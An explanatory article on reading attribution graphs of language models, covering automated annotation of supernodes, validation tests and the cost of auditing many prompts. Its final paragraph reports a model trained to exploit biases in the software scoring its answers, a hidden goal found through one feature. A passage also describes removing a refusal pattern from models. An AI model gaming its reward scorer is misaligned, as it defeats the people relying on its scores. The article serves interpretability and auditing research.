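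Even the largest surrogate for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt, the software makes up the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. It also freezes the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as it was on that prompt. Both adjustments change with the prompt, so each graph explains only one output token on one prompt.

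Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Removing the least influential nodes cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. Researchers then group nodes with similar roles into labelled supernodes. For instance, one model had three features for the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers put all three in one supernode because the model was completing an acronym and only the initial D mattered.

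### The hidden step between Dallas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have first worked out that the state was Texas, which the prompt never mentions, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

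In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate others that promote naming a capital. Together these promote "Austin". The graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", which skip the "Texas" step.

A graph describes the surrogate, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the result on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". To find the "California" features, they had to make a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland.

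### One to two hours per graph

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot the key steps in some graphs in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before running any tests. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) also says that annotating a graph fully can take one to two hours. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, compared with just over eight hours for 1,000 explanations at 30 seconds each. Beginners may take much longer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to annotate the Dallas graph by hand, which took several days.

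Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the graphs for the other prompts take as long to read, a user would spend four to eight hours reading for each useful graph.

Each graph covers one token, so explaining every token of a 300-token answer would take 300 graphs. Researchers avoid this by choosing a token where something interesting seems to happen, such as the last word of a rhyme.

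Researchers can work one prompt at a time because they don't have to act on every output. A researcher can study ten graphs and ignore the rest, while a fraud analyst has to decide on every payment she receives. The number of outputs becomes a problem for someone who wants to know whether a model ever relies on something strange or dangerous, because she can't tell in advance which prompt would reveal it.

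### A language model as annotator

Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. Patel and colleagues gave descriptions of the features to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and asked it to sort them. The graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five passages of text that activate it, plus the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. It then groups the features in three phases:

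1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the three likeliest next tokens, and proposes named supernodes.
2. It goes through the remaining features 50 at a time. It adds each one to a supernode or leaves it ungrouped, and only rarely creates a new supernode.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

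This costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes and about 60 cents for a graph of 585 nodes. A thousand graphs would cost $30 to $600. People paid $60 an hour would cost $60,000 to $120,000 for the same work.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five out of ten passages that activate the supernode's features. Guessing would score 10% on the first test and 50% on the second.

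| Who formed the groups | Features per group | Feature test | Passage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The passage test is close to a tie. GPT-5 mini did much better on the feature test, but that test favors its method, because it groups features with similar descriptions and the test is to pick the description most like the group's. People may group features that have the same role in the graph even when their descriptions differ, as with "digital" and its initial D. The test also takes its wrong answers from ungrouped features, so fewer plausible ones remain once GPT-5 mini has sorted every feature. This may be why its score rises to 93.4%.

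Patel and colleagues also made graphs for 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the hidden state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features for the state or country that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. This is good evidence that the labels were right, but the researchers knew which state or country to look for in each graph.

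### Other evidence that a grouping is right

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their behaviour over a set of prompts. For each prompt, the software records which input words a neuron's activity depends on and which next words it promotes. It measures how similar two neurons are on each of these, treats negative similarities as zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, 2ab/(a + b). If two neurons respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but promote mostly different ones (b = 0.1), their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. This helps to put neurons with opposing effects in separate clusters. The software averages the combined similarities over the prompts and uses them to cluster the neurons, and language models then describe each cluster. The user has to choose the number of clusters.

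Another language model tested the descriptions by using them to predict how each group of neurons would behave. On eight groups that people had formed, predictions from the automatic descriptions and from one expert's descriptions correlated about equally well with the neurons' dependence on input words (0.77 and 0.78). The automatic descriptions did better at predicting effects on the next word (0.81 against 0.65). But the software kept the best of 20 automatic descriptions by this same measure, and there was only one expert, so the advantage of the automatic descriptions may be smaller than it looks.

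Arora and colleagues also switched clusters off one at a time. Without the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most of the 64 clusters had little effect, so this kind of test supports only some of the labels.

A large effect doesn't prove that a label is right, either. In a study of a prompt that sometimes led a model to give harmful medical advice, switching off one cluster cut harmful answers from 28% to none. The cluster was labeled "urgent medication reminders", but Arora and colleagues think it mainly helps the model follow instructions in general.

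*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026; first posted in November 2025) describes a method that runs each feature on four or five extra prompts written by a language model. The software labelled one feature in the Dallas graph "Say (capital)" because, on the extra prompts, it was active on various small words that came just before "capital". In the Dallas graph itself, the feature was active on the word "is", so without the extra prompts it might have seemed to detect that word. Fixed rules assign the labels, so a user can trace any label back to the rule that produced it, which she can't do with GPT-5 mini's choices.

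Their main test resembles the swap of Texas for California. For each of 49 other states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified those for Texas, Dallas and Austin. The model's answer changed to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 with automatic labels, 38 with human labels and none with random features. People had annotated only the Dallas graph, so both versions relied on automatic labels for the other states.

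Across all 2,450 pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps worked, compared with 0.7% for random features. The method did about as well on book authors (77.8%) but worse on company founders (41.7%) and painters (18.9%). A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of features worked at any strength the software tried, so a single swap chosen in advance would work less often. The random features also got several attempts, though, so the gap is convincing. Swapping features gives stronger evidence than scoring how well a description fits, but researchers can run such a test only when they already know the steps a prompt requires.

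### The 990 graphs that nobody read

Patel and colleagues also used their method to look for anything unexpected. They took 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and cut each one off before a word that Gemma predicted correctly but without great confidence. GPT-5 mini labelled the graphs, and GPT-5.4 then scored each one from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as whether it contained a hidden step or several competing answers. The researchers used these scores to pick ten graphs for review and found two of them interesting.

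One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and when Gemma kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. It may instead just associate "North Fork" with rivers, and they report no test that would distinguish between these explanations. The other prompt was about a film that won the Academy Award for "Best", and the continuation was "Animated". The graph had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other award categories.

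The filter cut the reading from up to 2,000 hours to at most 20, but nobody knows what the other 990 graphs contained. This matters a great deal for a safety audit, though hardly at all for finding ideas to investigate, which is what Patel and colleagues wanted. Lindsey and colleagues warn that even without a filter, their method has a significant chance of missing safety-relevant computation.

The researchers could estimate the loss by reading some of the rejected graphs at random. Reading 50 would take 50 to 100 hours. If none of those were interesting, the 990 could still plausibly contain more than 50 interesting ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers would have to read about 450 to be equally sure that there were fewer than five, and about 940 to be equally sure that there were none.

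Anyone who relies on the filter has to trust two more black boxes, the annotator and the judge. GPT-5.4 saw the labels and some of the feature descriptions but not the links between features, even though a graph is meant to show how features affect each other. Its instructions also drew on mechanisms from earlier case studies, including the Dallas example, with one catch-all category for anything else. It may therefore be better at finding more examples of known mechanisms than at finding new ones.

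The judge also had to give a one-sentence reason for every score. That makes 5,000 more explanations for 1,000 graphs, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours.

### Coarse labels and missing information

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. Some features compute the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5, while others estimate that the total is around 92, and together these give 95. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the features for the 6, after which the model's answer changed to 98.

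Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems on Gemma to see whether it would find this structure. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that described a mechanism of arithmetic. About 65% of the names referred to symbols on the page, such as "plus sign", and 29% referred to producing a number. The supernodes still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the passage test, so a grouping can be coherent without explaining how the model gets its answer. Gemma may add numbers differently from Claude, which could account for part of the failure.

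Replacing GPT-5 mini with a person might not solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from example passages. They thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it actually detected "6 + 9", and they found the errors only when they plotted each feature's activity over all two-digit additions. GPT-5 mini had no such plots, so providing better evidence about each feature may help more than finding a better reader.

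Attribution graphs leave out some information, and no reader, human or machine, can recover it from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that depended on the frozen attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out more generally that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone.

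### Describing many prompts at once

The surrogate's features also have connections that don't depend on any prompt, and a map of these would be a global explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found such maps mostly hard to understand, partly because two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect.

More recent work combines results from several prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that clusters prompts the model processes similarly. For each cluster, the method finds a circuit, which is a part of the model that reproduces the model's behaviour on those prompts. SplitSD4X similarly fits one surrogate to each subgroup of incidents. When the researchers mixed prompts from two tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Circuits from one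 task were highly faithful to the model on that task and close to useless on the other.

Such a summary is possible only if the graphs have enough in common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs for 100 prompts for each of several concepts, including toxicity and sentiment, and finds that the graphs share a core of features but differ in their other features. Someone who reads only one graph could easily mistake a feature specific to that graph for part of the core.

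Combining the graphs raises the same difficulty as averaging feature attributions. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) presents a method that scores each feature on m phrasings of the same fact and combines the scores Φ as

( (1/m) Σ Φᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = ½ the formula favours features that matter in every phrasing, and with p = 2 it favours features that matter a lot in only a few. Suppose one feature scores 4 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 16 on one and 0 on the rest. The first feature gets 4 either way. The second gets 1 with p = ½ but 8 with p = 2, so the choice of p determines which feature ranks higher. A user looking for rare behaviour would want the higher value of p.

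In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used Patel and colleagues' approach to study how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They grouped influential features into concepts shared across responses to produce graphs that summarized whole models instead of single outputs. These graphs only supplemented their main experiments.

To test what causes refusals, the researchers used a simpler method. They measured the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Removing this pattern from two models made them less likely to refuse to engage, but did not reliably make their responses safer. The experiment covered hundreds of disclosures without requiring anyone to read a graph for each one.

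A feature found in one graph can also be checked on other prompts with little effort. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers. They found a feature that represents those biases and ran it on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and on only one when they were not. Counting these activations told them about the model's general behaviour without their having to read 100 graphs. But they already knew about the model's hidden goal, and an auditor who doesn't would first have to find the right feature among millions.
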